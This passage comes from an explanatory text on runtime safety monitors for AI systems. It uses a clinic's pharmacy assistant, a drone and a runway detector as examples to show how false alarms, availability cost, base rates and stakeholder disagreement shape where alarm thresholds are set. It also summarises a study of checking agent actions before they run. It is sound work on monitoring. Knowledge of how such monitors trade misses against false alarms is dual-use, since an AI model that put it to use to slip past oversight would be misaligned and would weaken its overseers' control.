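The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors with little downside when measured by the first method, but it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80% when measured by the second. A stop ended the simulated journey, so one early false alarm could prevent the rest of the trip. A real car could continue after stopping, so it would lose less of the trip.

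False alarms can also make a system less safe. In another experiment, a drone had to find an emergency landing place, and a monitor could reject places that looked dangerous. If it rejected all of them, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when each place was judged separately, but 0.108 when judged by where the drone finally landed, because rejecting a good place sometimes left only worse ones.

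The clinic has the same problem if its software blocks a correct instruction to call an ambulance. When the software blocks an answer, it should therefore always show the patient something else, such as the duty pharmacist's number and advice on when to call emergency services. The clinic should also review a sample of blocked answers, or it will stop learning which of its alarms are false.

These measures can still hide many false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to an AI that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. It defines availability cost as the share of safe images that a monitor wrongly rejects, which is the false-positive rate. By that definition, setting A would have a safety gain of 0.9 and an availability cost of only 0.01, although it would block about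 11 good answers for every bad one. Reports of these measures should therefore also give the base rate.

Checking also takes time and computing power. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) compares ways of checking an AI agent's actions before they happen. It measures how many violations still get through, how well the agent does its tasks, how many checks are made, and how long they take. Letting fewer violations through generally required more checks, but a method that chose which actions to check was almost as safe as checking them all.

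### Who decides what a miss costs

People at the clinic will probably disagree about how much a miss matters. Pharmacists know what an overdose does to a patient. The manager pays for the hours spent on false alarms. Misses harm patients, but patients also lose out if software blocks good answers or pharmacists have less time for them.

The pharmacists and the manager may not have to agree on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If there is enough time to read every alert, setting A is better whenever a miss is more than 45 times as bad. If the pharmacists say 300 and the manager says 60, they should both choose setting A despite the fivefold difference. If the manager says 20, the disagreement affects the choice, and they should discuss where it comes from. They may disagree about how often patients follow bad advice, which the clinic could investigate by phoning some patients.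 Or they may disagree about how much the clinic should spend to prevent an injury, which data can't settle.

The operator of a system should not decide alone how sensitive its alarms are. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that restricts its own model can face financial, legal and reputational risks, and may fall behind less careful competitors. Even a well-meaning operator can overlook some of the people affected. At Microsoft, data scientists and engineering teams chose the thresholds together, partly by business impact. A fault that affects the customers of one small telephone company has little effect on the whole business, but it may be serious for those customers.

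One reasonable way to divide these decisions is for the pharmacists to estimate how harmful each kind of violation is, patients' representatives to help set the maximum number of misses the clinic will accept, and the manager to decide how many hours of review to pay for. If those hours are too few to keep misses within the limit, the clinic should stop the assistant from answering the riskiest questions until it can meet the limit, instead of quietly raising the threshold. It should also record the agreed figures and the reasons for them in the specification, so that the next manager can't change them unnoticed.

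An average can also hide differences between groups of patients. If the detector catches 90% of violations overall but only 50% of those in Polish conversations, the clinic may meet its target even though a dangerous answer in Polish is five times as likely as average to go unflagged. The people who set the limit should see the results for each group.

### Very severe violations

For the worst failures, the cost rule can justify a very large number of false alarms. Suppose the assistant fails to send a patient with chest pain to emergency care about once a month, or once in 300,000 conversations. A detector that catches this failure and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 300 false alarms for each correct alert. At $3 each, these would cost $900. If one in 100 correct alerts saved a life, the clinic would pay $90,000 per life saved, which most people would probably consider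 worthwhile.

These alerts should go to a separate queue. Fewer than one in 300 is correct, so mixing them with a pharmacist's other alerts might make her trust all her alerts less. Reviewing ten a day takes only half an hour, and she may be more willing to keep reading them if she knows why nearly all are false.

This reasoning is limited because its numbers are often guesses. If a failure has never happened, nobody knows whether its probability is one in a million or one in a billion, and a large enough estimate of the harm will justify almost any number of alarms. Each rule can look reasonable by itself, but ten rules that each raise ten false alarms a day would together raise 100, as many as setting A. The clinic can treat only a few rules this way, and its pharmacists should choose them by comparing all the candidates at once.
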